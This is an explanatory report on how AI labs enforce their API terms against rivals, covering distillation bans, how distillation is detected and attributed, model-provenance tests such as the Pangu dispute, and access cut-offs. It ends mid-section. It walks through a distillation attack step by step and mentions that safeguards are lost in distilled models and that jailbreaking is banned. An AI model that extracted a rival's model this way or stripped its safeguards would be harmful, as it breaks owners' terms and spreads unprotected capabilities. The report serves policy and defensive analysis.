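# How AI Labs Police Each Other's Conduct

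## Why labs are each other's customers, and what their contracts forbid

Most people use large AI models developed by a few companies, known as labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and others in China. No AI regulator settles disputes between them, but they have begun to enforce rules among themselves. A lab that believes a rival has misused its model may close the rival's account, publish an accusation, ask a government to act, or sue. The labs may be building habits of restraint that make AI safer while legislators catch up, or they may be protecting their market and using safety as a respectable justification.

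Many of these rules are clauses in ordinary sales contracts. AI labs can use them to police their rivals because those rivals are also their customers.

### How a lab sells access

A lab usually keeps its best model on computers it controls and charges customers to send it requests. Consumers do this through a chat application, while businesses mostly use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. An API customer opens an account, gets a secret key that identifies its traffic, and pays by the amount of text it sends and receives. Customers usually don't negotiate the contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, it takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it or first uses the service, whichever happens earlier.

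This arrangement lets the lab switch off a key at any time and keep its safeguards in place, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A lab gives up both kinds of control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. xAI released Grok 2, an older model, this way, under a licence that allows research use, as well as commercial use by anyone who follows xAI's acceptable use policy. That condition formally binds the user, but xAI has no account to close if the user breaks it, and a competent user can train the safeguards away.

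AI labs buy access to each other's APIs for several reasons, most of them routine. A lab with a new model runs the same test questions through its competitors' models to compare scores. Its safety staff may do the same with dangerous requests, to see which models refuse. Its programmers may prefer another lab's model for writing code. Sometimes a lab wants the answers as training material. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, described the first use when he testified in Musk v. Altman that "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI," according to the lawyer Sarah Tishler's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026).

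Labs also depend on each other for hardware. According to the share prospectus of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, quoted in a May 2026 post by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The deal makes Anthropic one of the largest customers a competing lab could have, and it gives SpaceX leverage over Anthropic that doesn't depend on API keys.

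### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The method dates from the mid-2010s. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a sample prompt that begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and goes on to ask for insights with complete reasoning. A lab that wanted its own model to analyse data better could train it on the teacher's answers to such prompts.

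1. It writes many versions of the prompt, say 50,000, each with a different small task attached. One might contain a table of monthly sales and the question why revenue fell in March.
2. A script sends every version to the teacher through the API and stores the replies. For the sales table, the teacher might answer that orders held steady while refunds doubled, and show the arithmetic.
3. The lab shows its own model each prompt and adjusts the model's parameters until the teacher's reply becomes the likely continuation.
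4. It tests the student on tables that were not in the collection. If the training worked, the student now handles new tables much as the teacher would.

The third step has a simple mathematical form. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's reply. Training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

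which is large when the student finds the teacher's next token surprising and small when it would have written the same thing. A lab that owns the teacher can do better still, because it can see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. An outsider mostly sees only the text that came out.

A distiller can use a teacher model for more than copying its answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had also asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against a checklist and to write out the reasoning that might have led to an answer already given. The grades supply the scores for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An API account is enough for all of this because, as Tishler points out, the distiller never accesses the teacher's parameters.

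Nobody objects when a lab distils its own model. Labs routinely turn a large, expensive model into a small one that costs less to run, and sell the small one to customers who do not need the large one. The lab paid for the large model, owns the small one and has made no promise to anyone about either. OpenAI's agreement expressly lets customers do something similar by using its outputs to adjust models that OpenAI offers for that purpose.

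Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it. The accusing labs call this a "distillation attack". It is attractive because it saves money. Tishler compares the reported cost of developing ChatGPT-5, more than $2 billion, with about $6 million for R1, a DeepSeek model that OpenAI alleges DeepSeek built partly on ChatGPT's outputs. The comparison exaggerates the saving, since the larger figure covers development and the smaller one only the marginal computing cost of training. Even so, distillation can save a lab a good deal of work that the teacher's owner had to pay for.

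### What the contracts forbid

The four American labs each publish standard terms for business customers. OpenAI has its Services Agreement, Anthropic has its commercial terms, and Google has its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). xAI now contracts under the name SpaceXSI, and its rules are in its *Terms of Service* (2026) and an acceptable use policy that SpaceXSI (2026) put into effect in August. The clauses that affect rivals fall into three groups.

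| Lab | Training on outputs | Building a competing product | Excluded places and owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | No separate ban in the agreement | Access only from "Supported Countries and Territories"; nobody on US restricted-party lists |
| Anthropic | No access "to train competing AI models" | No access "to build a competing product or service" | Access only under its Supported Regions Policy |
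| Google | "You may not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | No separate ban in the Gemini terms | Access only "within an available region" |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | No use of output "to train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" | No "products or services that compete with SpaceXSI, whether directly or indirectly" | Nobody on US sanctions lists, and no company that such a person owns by half or more |

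OpenAI's wording in the table comes from the May 2025 version. OpenAI has since issued a version dated January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, an archive of company terms, had recorded no changes to it by October 21. The ban was already in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). It remained after the reissue, at least in OpenAI's general terms of use, according to Cornelißen (2026), *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, a German article from late November.

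The training ban restricts what customers do with text after they receive it, even though the text belongs to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all assign ownership of outputs to the customer, and Google disclaims ownership. Customers may print the answers, sell them, or use them to run a company, but may not train a rival model on them. The ban therefore depends on the contract rather than on the lab's ownership of the text, which is one reason to doubt how well it would hold up in court.

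The ban on training models on outputs varies in scope. OpenAI, and generally Google, forbid only training models that compete with theirs. xAI forbids training any AI system unless the customer's order form allows it, so a hospital that used Grok's answers to train a small program for sorting letters without that permission would be in breach. Anthropic's commercial terms refer to competing models, but its separate Usage Policy, as Cornelißen notes, forbids training any AI model on outputs without permission, and names "model scraping" and "model distillation". In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) forbade users to "develop machine learning models or related technology" with its services. The 2026 Gemini terms are generally narrower, but still forbid customers to train any model, competing or not, on answers that draw on Google Search.

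Read literally, the training ban also covers more than distillation. Code is output, so an engineer at a rival lab who has OpenAI's model write part of a training program is using output to develop a competing model. Google's phrase, "use the Services to develop models", covers this use even more plainly. Labs may therefore be in breach when they use a rival's model for coding, one of the most common reasons for buying it, even if they use none of the output as training data.

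The ban on competing products depends on the purpose for which a customer uses the access, so a customer can break it without training a model. Suppose a company builds a coding assistant that sends every request to Claude. Anthropic sells access for this purpose, "to power products and services" that customers offer to their own users, but it also sells a coding assistant of its own. The clause doesn't define what counts as competing, so it is unclear whether the company's product is banned. OpenAI's rule on models has the same gap. Its agreement ends with definitions of nearly sixty terms, but "compete" is not among them.

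The access ban depends on who the customer is, so a barred customer breaks it just by logging in, however innocent the use. Anthropic said in February 2026 that, for national security reasons, it did not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese retailer's Singapore subsidiary that uses Claude to write marketing emails therefore breaks this rule, but no other. A Californian start-up may have an account, but it breaks the training ban if it trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers. Public argument tends to treat the two bans as one, because the labs that Anthropic accused in February were Chinese and, by its account, were also collecting training data.

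These clauses restrict competition and don't mention safety. A lab that trained on Claude's outputs would break Anthropic's rule even if it reproduced every one of Claude's safeguards. A hobbyist who used OpenAI's outputs to train a harmful model that competed with nothing would not break OpenAI's rule on competing models, though other parts of the agreement might well prohibit the use. A thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, reproduces what appears to be Anthropic's own explanation of the ban, in which the company gives a commercial reason, complaining of customers "essentially using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors to our service". The company then discusses the work it puts into making Claude safe.

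In support of the second reason, Anthropic argues that a student model is unlikely to inherit its teacher's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without the protections. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks how much distillation adds to the threat. If Anthropic's argument is right, a clause about competition could still serve safety, since the companies best able to copy a leading model are mostly competitors. But the safety benefit would be incidental to the clause's wording, and the clause would stop careful copyists as well as careless ones.

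### No exception for tests

None of the four contracts has a general exception for benchmarking (scoring models on a fixed set of questions) or for safety tests by outsiders, so they give little assurance to a rival that only wants to compare or check a model. OpenAI's agreement has a clause headed "Permitted Exception", but it only lets customers train programs that sort or classify data, if they keep those programs in-house, and adjust OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service.

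Restrictions on training do not forbid benchmarking, because a customer who records scores and discards the answers has not trained a model. But a lab usually measures a competitor's model in order to improve its own, and under Anthropic's terms, whether access is allowed depends on its purpose. xAI's contract adds another obstacle by treating "performance information relating to the Services" as confidential. A customer who published Grok's poor test results could face a complaint for publishing them, even if the test was sound.

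Safety testing is more exposed to these restrictions, because testing a safeguard means trying to get round it. OpenAI tells customers not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Google forbids even trying to. xAI's policy prohibits "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection", all of which mean tricking a model into doing what it should refuse. It exempts anyone who is "part of an official Red Team" (a group that a company appoints to attack its own system) or has xAI's "official written consent". The January 2025 version asked for xAI's "official blessing" instead. Under either wording, the lab being tested chooses its testers, which is awkward for rivals and academics. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, a study of January 2026, describes special access for researchers as shrinking, turning into a paid product or disappearing. It suggests that academics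 increasingly use the API as ordinary customers.

The missing exception matters because testing and distilling look alike to the seller. Both involve asking large numbers of structured questions and systematically storing the answers. As Tishler observes, to prove distillation a lab would have to show that the stored answers were used for training and not just to report test results. In an anonymous post of November 24, 2026, the writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The writer said that the company trained no models and that automated tests of its own software might have prompted the accusation. Cornelißen, who reported the post, found nothing to confirm it. The writer had not published Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented. The post is weak evidence about Anthropic, but it shows what an honest tester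 would have to prove and how little in the contract would help.

### Rules without a referee

In the study of institutions, a norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow and are willing to enforce, whether or not it is law. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as lost access, public blame or damages. Self-policing means that an industry's own firms enforce its rules, individually or through a body they set up. When a lab polices a rival through its terms of service, scholars would call this informal governance. The lab, a private firm, writes the rule, decides whether the rival has broken it and imposes the penalty, jobs that a legal system divides among different people.

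The contracts let the supplier set the rules and judge whether a customer has broken them. Anthropic may change its terms on 30 days' notice, and a customer who dislikes the change can leave. It may also suspend an account when it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer has broken the use restrictions, without first showing its evidence. xAI may block particular requests "without prior notice and in its sole discretion" if it reasonably believes that a violation has occurred. Before suspending a whole account, it must normally give the customer at least two business days to fix the problem, except in urgent or repeated cases. Fees continue to accrue during the suspension.

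A customer can take a dispute to a neutral arbitrator or court, but only after the penalty has already done harm. Anthropic's terms provide for 45 days of informal talks and then private arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin. OpenAI's provide for 60 days of talks before arbitration, and xAI's send disputes to the courts of Wichita County, Texas. Even a customer who wins can recover little. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer who breaks the use restrictions may have to compensate OpenAI for lost profits, but OpenAI does not owe a customer lost profits for a mistaken suspension unless it acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

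Outsiders can see little of how labs use these powers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2024) examines the policies of ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published what they prohibited, and they had chosen most of the prohibitions themselves, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy and only two gave users any justification when they enforced it. These figures are three years old and concern misuse in general rather than rivals. A lab may have good reason to hide its methods from people who would evade them, but labs can hardly learn a shared norm from penalties that nobody explains.

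It is also unclear whether the ban on training a competitor is a norm. Every lab wants the clause when it is selling, which is why the four versions are similar. A norm would also have to restrain labs when they are buying. The best evidence on whether the ban does so is Musk's testimony under cross-examination. According to Tishler, he admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, although xAI's own contract forbids its customers to distill Grok.

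## How a lab decides that a rival has broken the rules

Musk admitted in testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, so OpenAI did not have to prove it. Without such an admission, a lab has to use its own API records or the behaviour of the rival's model to infer what the rival did.

A full accusation of unauthorised distillation contains three claims: somebody used the model in a way that its terms forbid (breach), a particular company directed that use (attribution), and the company's own model improved as a result (benefit). Proving one does not prove the others. A reseller who opens accounts under false names has broken the terms, whoever its customers are, and a lab that collects a million answers may find that they barely help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes labs that acquired transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers.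 Such a lab could train on Claude's answers, and gain from them, without having accepted Anthropic's terms.

### Evidence in the seller's records

A lab that sells API access can see who pays for it and the source, content and time of each request. It usually starts with the prompts. An ordinary business asks about its own orders or code, so its prompts vary with its work. A distiller wants thorough coverage of one valuable skill, so it may send huge numbers of nearly identical prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic listed the signs of distillation as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training.

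The lab can then look for links between accounts. Accounts that seem unrelated but share a payment method or network address, and send requests with the same timing, probably belong to one operator. Anthropic reported shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek.

To identify the operator, Anthropic relied largely on request metadata, the technical details sent with each request. It said it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, another Chinese lab, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

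These clues differ in strength. Repetitive prompts are weak evidence that anyone broke the rules, because benchmarking produces them too. Shared payment details show that accounts are connected, but not who owns them. A match with named employees is much better evidence of who is behind the accounts, though it leaves open whether the company told them to do it. Timing mainly supports the other evidence, since any customer who follows AI news might switch to a new model on the day it comes out.

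Resellers make attribution harder because one pool of accounts can carry requests from several companies. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that it had tied to Alibaba. It says its policy is to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation and act against the whole operation, instead of banning reseller accounts one at a time. This makes enforcement more effective if the attribution is correct, but increases the damage if it is wrong.

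Other labs can sometimes corroborate an attribution. Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had observed the same actors on their own platforms. Matching observations would be strong evidence if each lab made them independently. But Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other labs, and a lab that searches for a pattern its partner has described is not making an independent observation.

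OpenAI made a more limited attribution in September 2026. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of a distillation campaign, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was related (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Without that distinction, readers could attribute the total activity in a campaign to one company.

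The hardest claim to support from a seller's records is that the rival benefited, since the seller normally can't see what a customer does with an answer. An exception is when a lab uses a competitor's model as a programming assistant, because it then sends its own code through the competitor's API. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Requests like these could show Anthropic how SenseTime used Claude's answers.

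Sokhansanj's question about how much distillation contributes has no firm public answer. Anthropic says that Claude's outputs helped train several named versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and that in its own experiments distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Those experiments make a benefit plausible, but only the accused lab could measure it in a particular model, by training that model once with Claude's answers and once without and comparing the results.

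### Evidence in the rival's model

Outsiders cannot read a seller's records, but they can question a released model and look for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs. The crudest sign is a model that identifies itself as another, such as a Chinese chatbot that introduces itself as Claude. This is weak evidence, because web pages contain many pasted chatbot conversations, and a model trained on them can learn to write "I am ChatGPT" even if its lab never queried OpenAI's API. The reply may also come from the other model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as their own. In that case, a reply that named Claude would be accurate and would not be evidence of how the lab had trained its own model.

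Writing style is a better guide, particularly its grammatical patterns. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tries to identify a student model's teacher from a list of candidates. Neither the similarity between the student's answers and each teacher's nor the probability each teacher assigned to the student's text reliably identified the teacher. Syntactic templates, which are grammatical patterns that recur even when the words change, carried a stronger signal.

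A method that must choose from a list of candidate teachers will name an innocent one if the real teacher is missing. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can decline to answer. It profiles each candidate's recurring patterns and drops the patterns that barely distinguish the candidates. Then it compares the student's distance from each candidate with the distances between the candidates. If the student is no closer to any candidate than the candidates are to each other, there are no grounds for naming a teacher. The method needs only text. In tests on public models that developers had trained further after distillation, it consistently identified the source.

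An older version of the student makes the job easier. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls it "quite difficult" to establish from a model alone whether a teacher was involved. It instead compares a model with an earlier checkpoint, a saved version from before the suspected distillation. One way to write the idea is to take a candidate teacher's answer $y$ to each prompt $x$ and average

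$$\log p_{\text{later}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{earlier}}(y \mid x)$$

over many prompts. The result is high if the newer version finds that teacher's answers much less surprising than the older one did. The method picks the teacher whose score is consistently highest. An outsider can usually calculate these probabilities only for open-weight models, and only if the lab has also released the earlier version. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that does without the teacher's parameters and the training data, but it still needs the student's parameters.

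Modern models have learned from each other, a problem that better statistics may not remove. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* notes that candidate teachers may be distilled from one another. A model could acquire Claude's habits from another model trained on Claude's answers, or from a public collection of them. Similar style is therefore evidence that a teacher's text reached the student, directly or indirectly, but only weak evidence that the student's developer broke a contract. Joachim Schaeffer, who co-wrote an August 2026 study suggesting that Moonshot may have obtained reasoning data from American models, told The Stack that "there's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior", though the behaviour was consistent with distillation.

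### Tests of descent

A model descends from another if its developer started with the other model's parameters and trained them further. Tests for descent check for copied parameters, so they cannot detect distillation, in which the developer never has the other model's parameters. They matter mainly for open-weight models, which another developer can present as original work.

Some of these tests need only the suspect model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the fact that further training usually changes a model only a little. It sends random prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and a set of unrelated control models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent more often than with each control. It treats descent as well supported only if every comparison is statistically significant. The controls are essential because unrelated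 models sometimes give matching answers.

*Stemma* (2026) relies more on the owner of the original model, who uses full access to that model to prepare test questions and then needs only text replies from the suspect model. But the method assumes that the suspect model's developer has not adapted the model or its interface to spot those questions and change the replies, which a developer trying to hide a copied model would have good reason to do.

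*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a developer's training data to test whether a suspect model was derived from the developer's own. Examples from late in training leave a stronger trace in a model than early ones. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should not show stronger traces of the later examples. If the suspect does, the developer can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. The test is more useful in a dispute than a similarity score alone because it comes with an error rate.

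### The Pangu dispute

The best-known public test of whether one large company's model was derived from another's had no such error rate. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, released Pangu Pro MoE as an open-weight model on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub arguing that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 14B.

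*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares the attention matrices of Pangu and Qwen. These are tables of parameters that govern how a model uses the other words in a text to process each word, and every layer has four. For each matrix type $M$ and each layer $l$, the researchers calculated the standard deviation $\sigma_l^M$, which measures how widely the parameters spread around their average. This gives a model with $L$ layers four curves, one $(\sigma_1^M, \dots, \sigma_L^M)$ for each matrix type. The researchers then calculated the correlation between Pangu's curve and Qwen's for each type. A correlation of 1 means that the two curves rise and fall together exactly.

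The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a wider comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also checked models with a known parent. NVIDIA's Nemotron, a further-trained version of Meta's Llama, had almost the same curves as its parent, as did two community models built on a smaller Qwen. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a design that splits parts of the network into specialised blocks. The closest parallel was an Alibaba model made the same way, and its curves also stayed similar to its parent's.

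Huawei denied that Pangu was copied from Alibaba's model. Its Noah's Ark Lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Critics also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (Zhang, 2025). Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and had licensed and marked it properly (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is consistent with that reply, because companies often reuse published code around parameters that they trained themselves.

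The correlation is worth taking seriously, but it isn't proof. The checks on known descendants show that the method can recognise a real one, but they are little help in estimating how often it would flag an unrelated model. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 is not far above what models from the same developer can reach. Twelve models also make 66 pairs, and the most striking of these will look unusual even if nothing is wrong.

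Later work shows what a stronger case would need. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that unrelated models had a similarity of about 0.4 when their attention patterns were simply compared. Measuring how those patterns changed when the prompt contained a contradiction cut the similarity to below 0.23. With 15 or fewer test prompts, unrelated models again looked misleadingly alike, and the paper settled on 60. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses a demanding control, comparing models that have the same design but different random starting parameters, which a good test of descent should tell apart. Its own test confirmed a Qwen-style model's lineage at every stage of training with p-values below 0.01, meaning that an unrelated model would match so well less than once in a hundred tries. Even at that threshold, comparing a new model with 100 unrelated ones should produce about one false match.

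Huawei could have strengthened its denial by releasing early checkpoints of Pangu, which would have helped show whether training started from random parameters or copied ones. Even proof that Pangu was derived from Qwen would not have settled whether Huawei broke a rule. Alibaba had published Qwen for others to use, so a breach would have depended on the licence's conditions.

### What outsiders can check

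The accuser in the Pangu dispute was obscure. The paper lists six names under the heading "Honest AGI Community", while Zhang reported that an unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub. These facts matter little to the calculation, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat it using the two models' public parameters.

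When a lab accuses a customer from its own records, outsiders know who the accuser is but cannot repeat its analysis. Anthropic said it published its February report "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The report describes the types of evidence and gives totals, one approximate prompt and a verdict of "high confidence", but it contains no logs or account records. OpenAI's September statement about Moonshot offered no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company told Johnson that it was withholding further details "for security reasons".

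Labs have a fair reason to keep their evidence secret. A detailed account of how a lab caught someone distilling its model would help the next distiller avoid the same mistakes, and raw logs could expose innocent customers' data. But the secrecy means readers have to trust a company with a commercial interest in the accusation. An independent auditor could examine the logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a judgement on each claim.

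Governments have provided some outside support for the labs' accusations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a September 2026 warning from three American security agencies. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American allegations lacked factual and legal grounds. The agencies' warning is valuable corroboration if they had their own intelligence, but it adds little if they relied on what the labs gave them.

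### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations when distillers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a lab has 300,000 customers, 30 of whom are distilling its model. Its detector catches 99% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so it flags about 30 distillers and 300 innocent customers.

The detector flags about 30 distillers. It also flags 0.1% of the 299,970 innocent customers, which is about 300 people or companies. Of the 330 customers on the list, roughly 9% are guilty. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of customers who distil, $s$ the share of distillers that the detector catches and $f$ the share of innocent customers that it flags, the chance that a flagged customer is guilty is

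$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.09.$$

Fewer false alarms would help much more than a higher catch rate, because the detector already finds nearly all the distillers. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent customers, about half the customers it flagged would be distillers.

A lab can also add a second check, as Anthropic does when it screens for dangerous requests. Its paper *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a program that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, so a false alarm from the first doesn't have to end in a refusal. In the example, a second check that still flagged 95% of the distillers and cleared 99% of the innocent customers would leave about 28 distillers and 3 innocent customers flagged. But this works only if the two checks make different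 mistakes. A company flagged for repetitive benchmarking will probably look just as suspicious to another program that reads the same prompts. Payment records or a conversation with the customer would add new information.

Accusations against large networks are much more likely to be correct. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in its February report. If 24,000 of the 300,000 accounts in the example belonged to distillers, about 99% of the same detector's accusations would be correct. A false accusation is therefore most likely when the accused is a single customer with no link to a known network. Neither of Anthropic's two reports gives an error rate for its distillation detectors, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation with real figures.

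A lab can avoid some of these judgements by restricting everyone. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announces a limit on how API customers may edit earlier parts of a conversation, to protect against distillation. It acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. For some models the limit covers only new accounts, but for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers all accounts. Honest customers may have to rewrite their software as a result.

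### Twenty-four hours to answer

The anonymous complaint of November 24, 2026 about Anthropic's 24-hour deadline may describe a false alarm of this kind. The writer blamed automated tests that the company ran whenever it changed its AI settings, to check that its software still worked.

The post drew more than 450 votes and nearly 100 direct replies on Hacker News, according to Cornelißen. Its author did not return to the discussion, and the story remains unconfirmed. In another anecdote, a user reported that an automated assistant had triggered a warning about "reasoning extraction" while working on tax forms.

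Several people who replied suspected a stolen API key. In its September report, Anthropic described a market in stolen access and said the keys most often came from legitimate customers who had accidentally exposed them. If that happened here, Anthropic's detector found a real breach but identified the wrong culprit. The accused company might still be in trouble, because Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

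A customer in this position has little recourse before the one-day deadline, because the contract provides for 45 days of informal talks and then arbitration. Anthropic can also ask a suspicious account to verify its identity and ban it if it fails, but passing the check doesn't show what the customer did with Claude's answers. Cornelißen advises companies to use separate keys for tests and live products, and to log the purpose of each request. Keeping dated versions of the test software would also help. Such records can make an innocent explanation credible, but they cannot prove that nobody trained a model on the answers, and Anthropic decides whether they are good enough.

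Anthropic could make the deadline fairer by telling the customer which key and which requests it had flagged. An honest company might then find a leaked key within hours. But a company that was distilling the model would learn which of its accounts Anthropic had detected, so a lab that wants to protect its detection methods has a reason to keep the notice vague.

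## Cutting off a rival's access

A lab can stop answering a rival's requests to its models. Since June 2025 Anthropic has cut off a coding company, OpenAI, every company with a Chinese majority owner, and the staff of xAI. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, a coding tool that xAI's parent company had just bought. The labs accused some of these customers of breaking their terms of service, and acted against others because of who owned them or seemed about to own them.

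### Windsurf

Windsurf sold a tool that let developers write code with help from an AI model of their choice. By early June 2025, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI would buy the company for $3 billion. Anthropic then cut most of Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, on less than five days' notice, according to The State of AI. Windsurf also did not get the new Claude 4 models, although The American Bazaar reported that competing tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have them from launch day.

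Anthropic didn't say Windsurf had broken a rule. It first said that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Co-founder Jared Kaplan then confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which may have been real but doesn't explain why Windsurf's competitors got the newer models and Windsurf didn't.

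Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, replied that the company had wanted to pay for full capacity and that Anthropic had refused, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Windsurf soon found other computing suppliers that could run the older Claude models. Its users could still reach Claude Sonnet 4 by opening their own Anthropic accounts and pasting their API key into Windsurf. OpenAI never bought the company. Windsurf's executives went to Google, and the rest of the business merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software.

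### OpenAI

When Kaplan made that remark, OpenAI already had access to Claude through the API. Its staff had connected Claude to internal tools and were systematically comparing it with OpenAI's own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The tests covered coding, creative writing and Claude's responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The API let OpenAI run the same tests on Claude and on GPT-5, which it was about to release.

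Anthropic's decision to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude became public on August 1, 2025. Christopher Nulty, a spokesperson for the company, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), the rule at issue was the ban on building competing products and training competing models. Neither Crouse nor The Decoder mentions any notice to OpenAI.

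OpenAI replied that it had used the API to measure progress, not to work on its own code. Hannah Wong, its chief communications officer, called it "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She said OpenAI respected the decision but found it disappointing, since OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic.

The two companies therefore disagreed about what OpenAI had used Claude for, which matters a great deal under Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's engineers were using Claude to build a competing product if they had it write software for training GPT-5, but the case is much less clear if they gave it programming problems only to see how GPT-5 compared. Different teams could have done each. Nulty's statement gives the timing of the use but little about its purpose, so an outsider has no good way to choose between the two accounts.

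Anthropic also promised, through Nulty, that OpenAI would keep its API access for benchmarking and safety tests. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude* reproduces the statement. The promise was more generous than Anthropic's standard contract, which has no exception for either purpose. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify for this access, although the statement names OpenAI.

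It remains unclear whether Anthropic kept the promise. On August 27 the two labs published a joint safety evaluation of each other's public models. According to AiNews' *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*, Anthropic revoked a different OpenAI team's access after that research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI founder, said the two events were unrelated. The joint tests show that Anthropic could separate safety researchers from other OpenAI staff, but not that OpenAI's testers had a working key afterwards. Claude scores in a later OpenAI paper wouldn't settle the question either, because OpenAI could have reached Claude through another company, much as Windsurf did. Confirmation from OpenAI that Anthropic had restored or preserved the access would be much better evidence.

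The cut-off came too late to affect GPT-5 much. Writing on August 4, Crouse expected the model to be released that month, and OpenAI (2025) had launched it by the time it published the joint evaluation. When OpenAI responded, it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

### Companies with Chinese owners

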